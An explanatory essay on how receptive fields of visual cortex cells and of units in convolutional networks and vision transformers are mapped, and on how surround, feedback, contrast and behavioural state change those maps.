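# Receptive fields of units in vision networks: how they are mapped and whether the maps survive changes elsewhere in the network

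## From cells in the cat's cortex to units in a network

The receptive field of a cell in the visual system is the part of the visual input where a stimulus can change the cell's firing. Physiologists often use the term to include the pattern the cell responds to as well as its location, such as a bright bar at a certain tilt on a certain spot of the retina. To map a receptive field, an experimenter shows many small stimuli, records how the cell responds to each, and marks the results on a chart.

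Researchers who study artificial neural networks for images have adopted both the term and the method. Anyone with a copy of such a network can feed it thousands of images and record the number that one unit, a simple computing element in the network, outputs for each. The result is a description such as "responds to curves that open to the left". Interpretability research, which tries to work out how trained networks reach their outputs, builds on such descriptions. But a map records only what a cell or unit did under the conditions of mapping. Every cell and unit works among many others, so the description may not hold when something elsewhere in the system changes. Researchers studying animals raised this possibility well before anyone considered it in networks.

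### Early maps of the retina

The physiologist Charles Sherrington introduced the term "receptive field" in 1906, for touch. In dogs with a severed spinal cord, tickling any point in a saddle-shaped area of skin on the back made the hind leg scratch, and he called that area the reflex's receptive field. Spillmann (2014), in *Receptive Fields of Visual Neurons*, credits H. Keffer Hartline with bringing the term to vision, where he used it for the small round area of a frog's retina in which light could excite a single optic nerve fibre.

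In his Nobel lecture, *Visual receptors and retinal interaction*, Hartline (1967) described isolating single fibres by hand. He picked up small bundles from the surface of the frog's retina and split them until one active fibre remained. Some fibres fired for as long as the light was on, some fired briefly when it came on and again when it went off, and some fired only when it dimmed. Each fibre's receptive field covered about a square millimetre of retina, and neighbouring fields overlapped heavily.

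His other animal was the horseshoe crab, whose compound eye has facets large enough to light one at a time. He first took its receptors to be independent of one another. Then he noticed that stray room lights often slowed the receptor he was recording, because they fell on its neighbours. In one experiment a receptor lit alone fired 53 impulses in a second and a half, and its neighbour lit alone fired 46. Lit together they fired 43 and 35. Hartline and his colleague Floyd Ratliff found that the loss in each depended on the current firing of the other. For two receptors,

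r₁ = e₁ − K₁₂(r₂ − r₀)

where e₁ is the rate at which receptor 1 fires when lit alone, r₁ and r₂ are the rates when both are lit, K₁₂ is the strength of the inhibition, and r₀ is the rate below which the neighbour has no effect. A matching equation holds for receptor 2, and for n receptors there are n equations to solve together. So even in a very simple eye, light on a receptor's own facet did not settle how fast it fired.

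*Discharge Patterns and Functional Organization of Mammalian Retina* (Kuffler, 1953) showed that receptive fields in the cat's retina have an internal structure. Kuffler moved a spot of light 0.2 mm wide across the retina around a single ganglion cell, one of the cells whose fibres form the optic nerve. At the centre of a typical field, the cell fired when the light came on. Half a millimetre away, the same spot silenced the cell until the light went off. In between, the cell fired both when the light came on and when it went off. Other cells had the reverse arrangement. The field also changed with the lighting, growing when the spot was brighter and shrinking when the background was brighter. A brighter background could hide the surrounding zone altogether, so Kuffler could change one cell's response from "on" to "on and off" by dimming the background.

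### Spots and bars in front of a cat

In the spring of 1958 David Hubel, who had developed a tungsten microelectrode for recording from single cells, met Kuffler and Torsten Wiesel in a cafeteria at Johns Hopkins Hospital. In *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, Hubel (1981) recalled the conversation as momentous for his future and Wiesel's. Hubel and Wiesel went on to map receptive fields in the striate cortex, also called primary visual cortex or V1, as Kuffler had done in the retina. Signals from the eye reach the striate cortex through the lateral geniculate body, a relay deep in the brain whose cells have round fields much like those in the retina.

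Hubel and Wiesel used twenty-four cats in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex* (1959). They lightly anaesthetised each cat and gave it a muscle relaxant to keep its eyes still, so it needed a ventilator to breathe. They widened the pupils with atropine and fitted contact lenses. They recorded the impulses of one cell at a time with a sharpened tungsten wire, which was insulated with lacquer and advanced by a hydraulic positioner. In some recordings they shone light directly into the left eye through an ophthalmoscope, and in others they projected spots and slits of light onto a large, dimly lit screen in front of the cat. They mapped each cell's receptive field on sheets of paper fixed to the screen, marking where light raised or lowered the cell's firing.

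A typical stimulus lasted about a second. They called an area excitatory, and marked it with crosses, if a spot there made the cell fire faster. They called it inhibitory, and marked it with triangles, if a spot there suppressed firing or if the cell fired only after the light went off. Of several hundred cells, they studied forty-five thoroughly, for two to nine hours each.

The maps differed from Kuffler's. One cell had an upright inhibitory strip, one degree of visual angle wide and four degrees long, with an excitatory area on each side. A five-degree spot that covered the whole field drew no response because the effects of the opposing areas cancelled. In another cell, the central strip was excitatory and the flanks were inhibitory. A small round spot in the strip drew a weak response, and an upright slit one degree wide and eight degrees long drew a strong one. The same slit laid horizontally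 drew no response, although it still crossed the responsive centre. The map explains this difference, since the upright slit fills the excitatory strip and adds up its effects, while the horizontal slit covers only a little of the strip and much of the inhibitory flanks.

Some cells responded too weakly to small spots to be mapped this way. For these, Hubel and Wiesel varied the size, shape and tilt of the stimulus until the cell responded clearly, which sometimes happened only when the stimulus moved.

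### Simple and complex cells

Three years later, in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) studied 303 cells in forty more cats and sorted them into two groups, simple and complex. They classified 233 as simple. A simple cell has separate excitatory and inhibitory regions with straight borders between them. The effects of light add up within a region and cancel between opposing regions. A map made with spots of light is useful because one can usually predict from it, at least roughly, how the cell will respond to shapes it has not been tested with, such as bars and edges. The count of simple cells may be too high, because 117 of the 233 were classified mainly by their responses to moving stimuli, and Hubel and Wiesel allowed that some of these might have turned out to be complex on further study.

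The remaining seventy cells were complex. Maps made with small spots did not predict their responses, and often no such map was possible. One complex cell fired in response to an upright edge with the light on the left, anywhere across a field sixteen degrees long, and gave the opposite response when the light was on the right. Lighting the whole field evenly had no effect. Another cell barely responded to anything the projector could produce, but fired strongly when the experimenters placed a black rectangle, such as a piece of tape, against the bright screen. The rectangle had to be horizontal, to within about ten degrees, but could be anywhere in the field.

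Hubel and Wiesel arrived at the tape by trial and error. They saw that an experimenter who stops at the first stimulus that works may overestimate or underestimate how complex the best stimulus is.

They also proposed how the cortex might build such cells. In their scheme, a simple cell receives excitatory connections from a number of geniculate cells whose excitatory centres lie along a line on the retina. A slit along that line drives them all at once, so the simple cell's receptive field has a long excitatory strip. The outer parts of the geniculate fields supply its inhibitory flanks. A complex cell receives excitatory connections from several simple cells with the same tilt but staggered positions. An edge at that tilt excites at least one of these simple cells wherever it falls within a wide area, so the complex cell responds to the tilt throughout that area.

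Hubel and Wiesel had only circumstantial evidence for this wiring and called their diagrams "obviously tentative". They found that the strips in simple fields were about as wide as the centres of geniculate fields, and they found no cells with fields intermediate between the round and simple types. In the fourth layer of the cortex, simple cells were common and complex cells rare, which suggested some separation between stages. Cells with the same preferred tilt lay together in columns running from the surface to the white matter, so connections between them would be short. This evidence makes a feedforward hierarchy plausible but does not exclude other inputs.

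### What the method held constant

A map of this kind requires constant conditions. The screen was blank and evenly lit apart from the stimulus, so any response from the cell was to that stimulus and not to a scene. The cat was unconscious and paralysed, so it could not look around, attend to anything or act. The experimenters usually showed one stimulus at a time, but they lit two regions together to show that opposing effects cancelled, and they stimulated both eyes at once to see whether the effects added.

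Hubel and Wiesel checked some of these conditions. In their first study, fields mapped through the ophthalmoscope and on the screen were alike, despite a large difference in light intensity. In the second, the layout of a field stayed the same for as long as they recorded from the cell, which was up to nine hours. Under deeper anaesthesia a cell responded more weakly, but while it responded at all, it still required the same shape, tilt and speed. Hubel had earlier recorded from awake cats moving freely, and he and Wiesel judged that the main differences in those cats were in the vigour and pattern of firing, not in the basic organisation of the fields.

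That is decent evidence that anaesthesia did not create the maps. It is much less informative about whether a cell's response depends on the rest of a natural image or on what the animal is doing, and the 1959 paper states that it contains no systematic study of fields under different conditions. Other researchers nevertheless took the work to show that the fields were fixed. Chirimuuta and Gold, in *The Embedded Neuron, the Enactive Field?*, describe this as the view that a cell's response properties depend solely on the cells that feed into it. Later recordings of context effects in the same area have put that view in doubt.

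### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network starts from an image stored as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. Its first layer holds a set of filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products, usually with a constant. Then it moves the filter along and repeats the sum. This operation is convolution. In symbols, the result at one position is

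z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where the x's are the numbers in the patch, the w's are the filter's weights and b is the constant. Each position has its own unit, whose value comes from this sum. All the units that apply the same filter make up a channel. Later layers work the same way, except that their filters cover a patch of every channel in the layer before, and so a unit further up receives input, indirectly, from a larger part of the image.

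Mapping is easier in a network than in cortex because all the units in a channel share a filter. Apart from effects at the image border, what an experimenter learns about one unit holds for the whole channel, whereas Hubel and Wiesel had to map each cell separately. The experimenter can also inspect the weights directly. Fu (2023) points out in *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks* that a first-layer filter is a picture of its best stimulus, because among patches of equal overall strength, the one with the same pattern as the weights gives the largest sum. AlexNet, the network that won the main image-recognition contest of 2012, has 96 such filters in its first layer, and many look like small striped patches or blobs of colour.

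In deeper layers, a unit's weights no longer show so directly what it responds to. One reason is rectification, in which the network replaces any negative sum z with zero, so that the unit's output is max(0, z). Without a nonlinear step of this kind, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single larger one. Another reason is pooling, in which the network reduces a small neighbourhood of a channel to one number, commonly the largest value. A feature can then shift slightly without changing the pooled value, much as the black tape could move about within the complex cell's field. Kunihiko Fukushima's Neocognitron of 1980 alternated layers of "S-cells", modelled on simple cells, with layers of "C-cells" that pooled their responses, and Fu traces today's convolutional and pooling layers back to it.

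An example from AlexNet shows the combined effect of these steps. Fu took two images of a square, identical except that light and dark were swapped, and traced the responses to them through to one second-layer channel. For clarity, the demonstration used only two of the first-layer channels that feed it. Both detect vertical edges, but with light on opposite sides. For either image, each first-layer channel gave positive values along one edge of the square and negative values along the other, and rectification set the negative values to zero. Pooling then downsampled the results, and the second-layer filter combined them. The two images produced almost identical outputs. A single linear filter could not do this, because reversing the contrast of its input reverses the sign of its response.

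### Vision transformers

A vision transformer, a newer kind of image network, first cuts the image into square patches. In a common set-up, a 224-by-224-pixel image yields 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A learned filter turns each patch into a token, a list of several hundred numbers, and the network adds a code for the patch's position. Many models include an extra token tied to no patch and read the final classification from it.

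Attention is the operation that lets tokens exchange information. From every token the network computes three further lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update token i, it compares that token's query with the key of every token j and converts the results into positive attention weights aᵢⱼ that add up to one. It then forms the weighted sum

aᵢ₁v₁ + aᵢ₂v₂ + … + aᵢₙvₙ

of all the values, passes it through a further set of learned weights, and adds the outcome to token i. Real models run several such operations side by side. The learned weights that produce queries, keys and values stay fixed after training. The attention weights do not, because the network computes them anew for each image. A convolutional filter always combines its inputs in the same proportions; attention combines them in proportions that depend on what is in the picture.

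Between attention layers, the network processes each token separately. It computes many weighted sums of the token's entries, applies a step similar to rectification to each, and uses the results to update the token. These intermediate elements are the units that researchers usually examine in a vision transformer. As in a convolutional channel, the same weights apply at every position. But after a single attention layer, a token may contain information from every patch in the image, so the network's connections alone no longer confine a unit to a small region.

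### Local descriptions, and four kinds of change elsewhere

Hubel and Wiesel's sheets of paper and a researcher's note that a unit "responds to curves" have the same form. Each is a local description: a statement of where and to what a cell or unit responds, obtained by varying the input and reading that one element alone. One can write the element's response as

r = f(x, c, s, N, w)

where x is the image inside the mapped region, c the rest of the image, s the internal state of the system, N the other cells or units present, and w the strengths of the connections. Mapping varies x and keeps everything else as it is. Every experiment has to keep something fixed, so this is no fault in itself. The trouble begins when people apply the description in settings where c, s, N or w has a different value, and there are four ways for that to happen.

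- The image changes outside the mapped region. An experimenter adds stripes around the bar to which a cell responds, or puts a different object next to a curve.
- The internal state changes while the weights stay fixed. An animal wakes up, attends to something or has just seen another picture. An ordinary image network carries nothing over from one image to the next, so a researcher has to bring the change about, for instance by adding a fixed set of numbers to the activity of one layer.
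- Other units disappear. In a network this is ablation: the researcher sets a unit's output to zero, or to its average, and runs the rest as before. Physiologists can cool or damage a brain area to similar effect.
- The weights change. Further training on new images does this to a network, and learning alters connections in a brain.

A network's wiring rules out some effects. If no path leads from a pixel to a unit, changing that pixel cannot alter the unit's response. In a network that passes activity strictly forward, removing a unit from a later layer cannot affect units in earlier layers. The cortex's wiring rules out few such effects, since many of its connections run backwards or sideways.

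A description of a cell can remain true even when a change elsewhere alters the cell's response. Suppose an experimenter plots a tuning curve of a cell's firing against the tilt of a bar. If a change elsewhere halves the firing at every tilt, the curve is lower but peaks at the same tilt, so "responds to upright bars" is still true. Deeper anaesthesia had roughly this effect on Hubel and Wiesel's cells. In terms of the formula, such a response is the product of a factor that depends on x alone and a factor that depends on everything else. If the peak moves to another tilt, or the cell begins to respond to something else entirely, the response can't be split this way, and the old description is wrong under the new conditions.

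## How a cortical receptive field depends on the rest of the brain

Later physiologists varied the conditions that Hubel and Wiesel had held constant. They put stripes around the stimulus, lowered its contrast, silenced other brain areas and recorded from awake, moving animals. All these changes affect how strongly cells in V1 fire, and some also affect the measured size of the receptive field. Far fewer experiments have substantially changed a cell's preferred orientation.

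### The surrounding image

A cell's classical receptive field is the region where a small stimulus makes the cell fire by itself. A stimulus in the surround, the region around that field, evokes no response when shown alone but alters the response to a stimulus inside the field. To measure how a cell adds up light over space, an experimenter centres a small patch of moving stripes, called a grating, on the receptive field and widens it step by step. The response usually rises to a peak and then falls as the stripes spread into the surround. This fall is called surround suppression, and a map made with small stimuli on a blank screen would not show it. Nurminen, Merlin and colleagues (2018), in *Top-down feedback controls spatial summation and response amplitude in primate visual cortex*, recorded from V1 in marmosets, which are small monkeys. The cells fired about 44 impulses per second on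 average at the patch diameter that evoked the strongest response, and about 21 when the patch reached far into the surround.

The border between field and surround also depends on the method. One can map the area where a small stimulus makes the cell fire, or enlarge a patch and take the diameter that gives the largest response. Cavanaugh, Bair and Movshon (2002) note that the first method usually gives a smaller field. So just outside this smaller field there is often a zone where a stimulus cannot make the cell fire by itself but strengthens its response to a stimulus in the middle.

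A pattern laid directly over the preferred one can also suppress a cell's response. Bonds (1989), in *Role of Inhibition in the Specification of Orientation Selectivity of Cells*, showed cats a base grating at the cell's preferred orientation and added a second grating, the mask, at various other orientations. The two gratings drifted at different speeds, so in simple cells Bonds could separate the part of the response that followed each. *Dual Inhibitory Mechanisms for Definition of Receptive Field Characteristics*, a later summary by Bonds, reports that the mask suppressed about two thirds of 52 cells. Most of the suppression was the same whatever the mask's orientation, so masks that evoked no response when shown alone still weakened the response to the base grating. According to Chirimuuta and Gold, the likely explanation is that the cell is inhibited by other cells that do respond to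 the mask.

The little evidence available suggests that human cortex also has surround suppression. In *The Effects of Context and Attention on Spiking Activity*, Self, Peters and colleagues (2016) recorded from two fine wires in the visual cortex of a woman being evaluated for epilepsy. The wires were probably in V3, an area beyond V1, and each picked up several cells at once. Responses were weaker when the surroundings had the same orientation as the stimulus in the receptive field than when the orientations differed.

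In V2, the area next to V1, the surround does more than scale a cell's response. It also affects how strongly the cell prefers natural image structure. In *Contextual modulation of sensitivity to naturalistic image structure in macaque V2*, Ziemba, Freeman and colleagues (2018) recorded the responses of 42 cells in anaesthetised macaques to two kinds of image. One was a synthetic texture with the statistics of a photograph, for example of a natural surface. The other was noise with the same mix of orientations and stripe widths, but without the relations between them that give the texture its structure. They measured preference as the difference between the two responses divided by their sum. This index averaged 0.08 with patches that matched the classical receptive field, meaning that the response to texture was about 17 per cent stronger than the response to noise. With the largest patches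 it averaged 0.18, or about 44 per cent stronger, although the middle of the image was identical at both sizes. For many of these cells, a description made with small patches would leave out most of the preference for natural structure.

The surround's effect is more complicated when the stimulus is a film of a natural scene. Haslinger, Pipa and colleagues (2012), in *Context Matters*, recorded 305 V1 cells in awake macaques watching films of grass, trees and the laboratory. They kept the film inside the cells' classical fields the same and either hid the surrounding part or, for 153 of the cells, played it backwards. In the median cell, firing differed reliably from the response to the original film for 23 per cent of the playing time when the surround was hidden and 19 per cent when it was reversed. Average firing rates barely changed, because the surround raised the rate at some moments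 and lowered it at others. A single scaling factor can't describe this effect, though a factor that changes with the surrounding scene might.

Haslinger and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the timing of each cell's impulses. The film inside the classical field accounted for about 60 per cent of what the model explained, and the surround, the cell's own recent firing and the local electrical field accounted for the rest. The whole model explained only about 5 per cent of the variation. They took this as a sign that interactions within the network dominate, but a model of individual impulses would also score low if the cell fired at random around a perfectly predictable rate. The comparison between films is better evidence, since it shows directly that the surround changed the response.

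### Divisive normalisation

Heeger (1992), in *Normalization of cell responses in cat striate cortex*, proposed a formula that covers much of this suppression. Each cell first computes a weighted sum of the image inside its field, much as a convolutional filter does. Call the result the cell's drive, D, and set it to zero if it is negative. The cell's response is its own squared drive, divided by a constant plus the squared drives of a large pool of cells:

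Rᵢ = k Dᵢ² / (σ² + D₁² + D₂² + … + Dₙ²)

The pool includes the cell itself and neighbours with many preferred orientations. The constant k scales the response, and σ sets how much contrast is needed before the response levels off. Contrast here means the difference in brightness between a pattern's light and dark parts.

Suppose k = 200 and σ = 10, and a grating at the preferred orientation gives the cell a drive of 10. The squared drives in the pool add up to 400, so the cell fires at 200 × 100 / (100 + 400) = 40 impulses per second. A mask at right angles to the grating adds nothing to this cell's drive, but it excites other cells and doubles the pool's total to 800. The cell's rate falls to 200 × 100 / (100 + 800), or about 22 impulses per second.

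If the pool's total is the same for a grating at any tilt, the mask lowers the cell's whole tuning curve without changing its shape. When the first grating is tilted so that the cell's drive falls to 5, the cell fires at 10 impulses per second without the mask and about 5.6 with it. The preferred orientation gives four times that response in both cases.

The formula also explains why responses level off. Doubling the contrast of the first grating doubles every drive, so the cell's squared drive becomes 400 and the pool's total 1,600, but the rate rises only from 40 to about 47. A mask of fixed contrast adds a fixed amount to the denominator, as a larger σ would, so the cell needs more contrast to reach any given rate. Bonds had measured this effect in 1989. On a plot of response against log contrast, the mask moved the curve to the right and hardly changed its shape.

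The account extends to the surround if the pool includes cells with receptive fields further out. Nurminen and colleagues compared a model in which the surround divides the cell's response with one in which the surround subtracts from it. The divisive model fitted better in 79 per cent of their cells, and the two models fitted equally well in the rest.

Normalisation preserves a cell's tuning only if all the stimuli being compared produce the same total activity in the pool. Differences in pool activity could be part of what happens in V2, where Ziemba and colleagues found that noise in the surround suppressed cells more than texture did. They suspected that V2 also has a broad excitatory influence that V1 lacks.

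The formula describes the result, and different circuits could produce it. Bonds found that impulses came in shorter bursts when a poor orientation had lowered the firing rate than when low contrast had lowered it to the same level, and concluded that at least two kinds of inhibition were involved. Wu, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Characteristics and dynamical signatures of recurrent cortical circuits during context-dependent processing*, fitted network models to recordings from awake mice. In their ten best models, one type of inhibitory cell supplied most of the inhibition when the stimulus was small, and a second type supplied most of it at the centre of the stimulated region when the stimulus was large. Most of the excitation came from neighbouring cells in the same layers of V1, and without it the models could not match the responses to small stimuli. If these models are right, even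 the response to a small spot on a blank screen depends heavily on nearby cells.

### Contrast and natural scenes

The size of a V1 cell's receptive field depends on the contrast of the stimulus, though physiologists long treated it as fixed, even when they studied surrounds. Sceniak (1999), in *Contrast's effect on spatial summation by macaque V1 neurons*, measured the same cells at high and low contrast and found that they summed light over an extent that was on average 2.3 times greater at low contrast. The effect appeared throughout V1 and did not depend on suppression from the surround.

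Whether the field really grows is a matter of interpretation. Sceniak explained the result as a widening of the excitatory region. Cavanaugh and colleagues could reproduce it by changing only the strength of the excitatory and inhibitory regions, not their size. If inhibition weakens more than excitation as contrast falls, the response peaks at a larger patch size even though neither region has changed size. On either account, a statement such as "this cell has a field one degree wide" is incomplete without the contrast used to measure it. Greene, Bartolo Orozco and colleagues also point out, in *Contrast adaptation in the receptive field structure of foveal V1 neurons*, that most of this evidence comes from cells that serve the retina outside the fovea, the small central region of sharpest vision.

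Gratings differ from natural scenes in many ways besides contrast. David, Vinje and Gallant (2004), in *Natural stimulus statistics alter the receptive field structure of V1 neurons*, recorded from awake macaques while showing them a rapid sequence of gratings and a sequence with the statistics of natural vision. They fitted one receptive field model to each set of responses and used both models to predict responses to new natural stimuli. The model fitted to natural stimuli was on average more than twice as accurate. The two models differed mainly in their inhibitory parts, so the grating model had the excitatory part roughly right but missed much of what suppressed the cell.

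The classical approach usually models a simple cell as a Gabor function, a patch of stripes that fades out towards its edges. Chirimuuta and Gold estimate that this model accounts for about half of a simple cell's response behaviour in anaesthetised animals, based on their reading of the literature and a personal communication from one physiologist. *Broadband visual stimuli improve neuronal representation and sensory perception* (2025) states that single V1 cells distinguish between natural images in ways that nobody could infer from their responses to gratings or Gabor patches.

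### Recent input

A cell's response to a pattern also depends on what came before it. Experimenters usually shuffle their stimuli to average out such effects, which also hides them. Bonds raised the contrast of a grating in three-second steps and then lowered it again. At any given contrast, cells fired less on the way down than on the way up. Averaged over 36 cells, the difference was equivalent to changing the contrast by a factor of about 2.3. Every cortical cell tested showed some difference, but no cell in the geniculate body did. In another test, an increase in contrast lasting only a twentieth of a second reduced later firing. These effects change the strength of a cell's response quickly enough to matter in ordinary vision.

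Gilbert and Wiesel (1992), in *Receptive field dynamics in adult primary visual cortex*, made small lesions at matching places in both retinas of adult animals and recorded from the same cortical sites before and after. Within minutes, receptive fields near the edge of the damaged area grew much larger, and cells whose fields lay well inside it stopped responding. After a few months these cells responded again, but to light falling on the intact retina around the lesion, so the original maps no longer showed where their fields were. A large region of the geniculate body was still unresponsive, so the recovery must have come mostly from changes within the cortex.

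The fast effect does not require a lesion. In *Dynamic changes in receptive-field size in cat primary visual cortex*, Pettet and Gilbert (1992) created an artificial blind spot by covering a cell's field with a blank patch and filling the area around it with moving patterns. After some minutes the field had expanded, on average about fivefold in area. It shrank again when the researchers stimulated its centre. In a later review, *Spatial integration and cortical dynamics*, Gilbert, Das and colleagues presented such results as evidence that the fields of adult cells change with context and visual experience.

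DeAngelis, Anzai and colleagues (1995) disputed this in *Receptive field structure in the visual cortex: does selective stimulation induce plasticity?* They repeated the artificial blind spot experiment in cats and mapped the fields by averaging the stimuli that came just before each impulse. They found no systematic change in the fields' size or internal structure, but the overall strength of the cells' responses did change.

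A change in the strength of a cell's responses could look like growth of its receptive field. Suppose a spot at the centre of the field gives the cell a drive of 10, a spot to one side gives it 4, and the cell fires only when the drive exceeds 5. An experimenter mapping with single spots will mark only the centre. If the cell's sensitivity doubles, the drives become 20 and 8, and the experimenter will mark both places. The mapped field is wider, but the side is still 40 per cent as effective as the centre. Greater sensitivity is a good explanation of the expansion after a few minutes of unusual input. It does not explain the cells that Gilbert and Wiesel found months after a lesion, which had lost all their original input and now responded to a different place.

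### Feedback from other areas

Hubel and Wiesel's wiring scheme left out the many connections that V1 receives from areas beyond it. Experimenters can test what these connections contribute by switching them off. The older ways to do this are cooling a whole area or injecting a drug into it. But silencing an area affects everything connected to it, so a change in V1 could be an indirect effect through other areas.

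Nurminen and colleagues avoided this by silencing only the ends of the fibres that run from V2 to V1. In three marmosets, they injected V2 with viruses carrying the gene for a light-sensitive protein, which reduces a nerve fibre's output under laser light. The protein spread along the fibres into V1. The researchers then shone the laser on V1 and shielded V2, so V2's cells kept working. Because a laser also warms tissue, which can change firing, they first found a safe range of intensities in cortex without the protein.

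The animals were anaesthetised and paralysed. An electrode with 24 contacts recorded cells at different depths while gratings of increasing diameter appeared on the screen, with the laser on in some trials and off in others. The laser significantly affected 41 of the 67 cells that responded to the gratings. Field size was analysed in 33 cells and defined as the diameter that gave the largest response.

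With feedback reduced, the mean diameter rose from 1.27 to 1.83 degrees of visual angle. The field grew in 76 per cent of cells, stayed the same in 15 per cent and shrank in 9 per cent. Responses changed as well:

| Size of grating | Laser off (impulses per second) | Laser on (impulses per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original field | 43.8 | 35.1 |
| Reaching into the near surround | 36.4 | 43.5 |
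| Reaching into the far surround | 20.9 | 19.8 |

The first two differences were statistically significant and the third was not. Reducing feedback therefore made cells respond less to stimuli of their original preferred size and more to somewhat larger ones, so a single scaling factor cannot describe the change. Suppression from the far surround was unaffected, probably because the fibres from V2 do not reach that far and those from more distant areas were still active.

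The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. For each cell, the researchers used the laser intensity that had changed its field most, which tends to make the average larger. The peak of a measured curve is also sensitive to noise. When they fitted smooth curves to the data and took the diameter at 95 per cent of the peak, the mean rose by only about 17 per cent, from 1.15 to 1.34 degrees. The increase was still significant, and a separate analysis indicated that noise could not have produced it. Fourteen cells had responded to at least two laser intensities. At the higher intensity, ten of them had a larger field and eleven responded significantly less overall, as expected if the feedback itself was responsible.

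A network model provides a possible explanation for how losing excitation widens a field. Feedback in the model excites both excitatory and inhibitory cells, but the inhibitory cells have a high threshold, so they stay silent when the stimulus is small. With less feedback, the stimulus must be larger before they fire, so the excitatory cells add up input over a wider area. Halving the feedback in the model widened the field by 20 per cent, compared with 44 per cent in the measured curves. The model did not account well for the 36 per cent of cells that responded less to gratings of every size.

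Two earlier studies, one in macaques and one in cats, had measured field size in the same way before and after cooling higher areas and found no systematic change. Nurminen and colleagues attributed the disagreement to differences in area, method and analysis. Their method is more selective than cooling, but they tested only three marmosets under anaesthesia, which is not enough to establish the result for primates in general.

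Feedback affects other properties too. In *Silencing “Top-Down” Cortical Signals Affects Spike-Responses of Neurons*, Huang, Wang and Dreher (2017) anaesthetised cats, cooled a higher area that processes shape, and recorded from area 19, an intermediate stage. Cooling changed the strength of the response in 10 of 28 cells and the preference for one direction of motion in 12. Of the 19 cells tested at several speeds, 7 came to prefer faster motion.

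Experiments in mice have begun to show how feedback is arranged. In *Cortico-cortical feedback engages active dendrites in visual cortex*, Fişek, Herrmann and colleagues (2023) used light to excite small groups of cells in area LM, which is thought to correspond to V2 in primates, and monitored thousands of cells in V1. The effect on a V1 cell was more often suppression when it and the LM cells covered the same part of the visual field, and more often excitation when they covered different parts. The ranges over which the two effects occurred overlapped widely, and each group of LM cells detectably changed only about three V1 cells on average.

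Feedback can make a cell fire with nothing in its classical receptive field. Keller, Roth and Scanziani (2020), in *Feedback generates a second receptive field in neurons of the visual cortex*, showed mice a grating with a blank hole over the field of the cell they were recording. Many cells responded to the stripes around the hole, though later than to a stimulus inside the field. Silencing higher visual areas weakened these responses, as did anaesthesia. A grating without a hole suppressed the cells. Mapping with small spots in an anaesthetised animal is therefore a poor way to find this second field. The second field also does not fit easily with the definition of the surround as a region where a stimulus alone evokes nothing.

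Not every late response comes from feedback. Macknik and Martinez-Conde (2008), in *The role of feedback in visual masking and visual processing*, argued that much of the earlier evidence for feedback in monkeys had a simpler explanation. Many cells fire again when a stimulus disappears, and the timing of this second burst depends on when the stimulus ends, which feedback triggered by its onset could not explain. Small eye movements can also carry a cell's receptive field across the edge of a figure, so that the cell seems to respond to the figure as a whole. These objections apply to experiments in which feedback is inferred from timing alone, but are much weaker against those in which silencing the feedback changes the response.

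### Attention, running and the pupil

The animal's state can change a response while the image stays the same. Self and colleagues found that cells in their patient fired more when the patient mentally traced a curve that passed through the cells' receptive field. In monkeys, attention raises responses at the attended place and can also change surround suppression and field size. Nurminen and colleagues pointed out that their manipulation of feedback from V2 altered the same three properties, so attention may work partly through that feedback. Even in anaesthetised cats, receptive fields are wider when the brain's electrical activity is synchronised than when it is not.

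In *Modulation of visual responses by behavioral state in mouse visual cortex*, Niell and Stryker (2010) let mice with fixed heads run on a floating ball. When the mice ran, their cells' responses to gratings more than doubled but orientation tuning hardly changed, which is close to pure scaling. Liska, Rowley and colleagues (2024), in *Running modulates primate and rodent visual cortex differently*, found much smaller effects in marmosets on a treadmill. In the part of marmoset V1 that serves central vision, responses mostly fell slightly during running.

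Some effects of state begin in the eye. Franke and colleagues (2022) found in *State-dependent pupil dilation rapidly shifts visual feature selectivity* that cells in mouse V1 became more sensitive to ultraviolet light, relative to green, within seconds of the animal becoming active. An active mouse has wider pupils, and the extra light makes the retina rely less on rods, the receptors for dim light, and more on cones. Widening a quiet mouse's pupils with a drug produced the same change in colour sensitivity. The change of state altered which stimulus worked best, so a colour preference mapped in a resting mouse would be wrong within seconds of the mouse becoming active.

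Models that predict responses can take such influences as inputs. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching natural videos. Besides the video, the network receives the animal's eye position, pupil size and running speed. After a short period of fitting to a new mouse, it predicted that animal's responses well, both to natural videos and to moving dots and other artificial patterns absent from its training. By contrast, David and colleagues had found that models fitted to gratings did poorly on natural scenes. The mouse results suggest that, at least in mice, a cell's dependence on context and state is regular enough to learn from data, although the model that captures it is a large network rather than a short description of what the cell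 responds to.

### What tends to stay the same

Orientation preference is the most stable property in these experiments. A V1 cell's tuning curve keeps roughly the same width at low and high contrast, even though at low contrast the response is much weaker and the field appears larger. Chirimuuta and Gold cite modelling work in which this constancy depends on inhibition from other cortical cells. A property can therefore be stable because the rest of the network compensates, and a cell cut off from its neighbours might lose that property.

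Orientation preference also usually survives the loss of feedback. When Huang and colleagues cooled the higher area in cats, preferred orientation or tuning width changed by 20 degrees or more in only 4 of the 15 cells they tested. In one of these, the preferred orientation shifted by 40 degrees, but only for bars moving in the cell's weaker direction, and it shifted back after the area had warmed up.

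Stability over days is harder to test, because an electrode may lose a cell overnight. In the human patient, one recording site preferred an orientation of 173 degrees in one session and 168 degrees on another day. The other site had no significant orientation tuning in its firing. In mice, researchers can use microscopes to find the same cells again after weeks. Marks and Goard (2021), in *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex*, tracked cells this way while showing the mice gratings and a natural film. Responses to the gratings stayed largely stable over several weeks, but the same cells' responses to the film drifted considerably more. A cell that responds stably to gratings may therefore still change how it responds to natural scenes.

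## Which pixels can affect a unit

Physiologists cannot trace every connection into a cortical cell, so they infer its receptive field from its responses, and the size they find depends on the contrast of the stimulus and the method. In an artificial network, a researcher can follow every connection from a unit back to the image to find an exact limit on which pixels can affect the unit. How much each pixel within that limit matters depends on the weights and the image.

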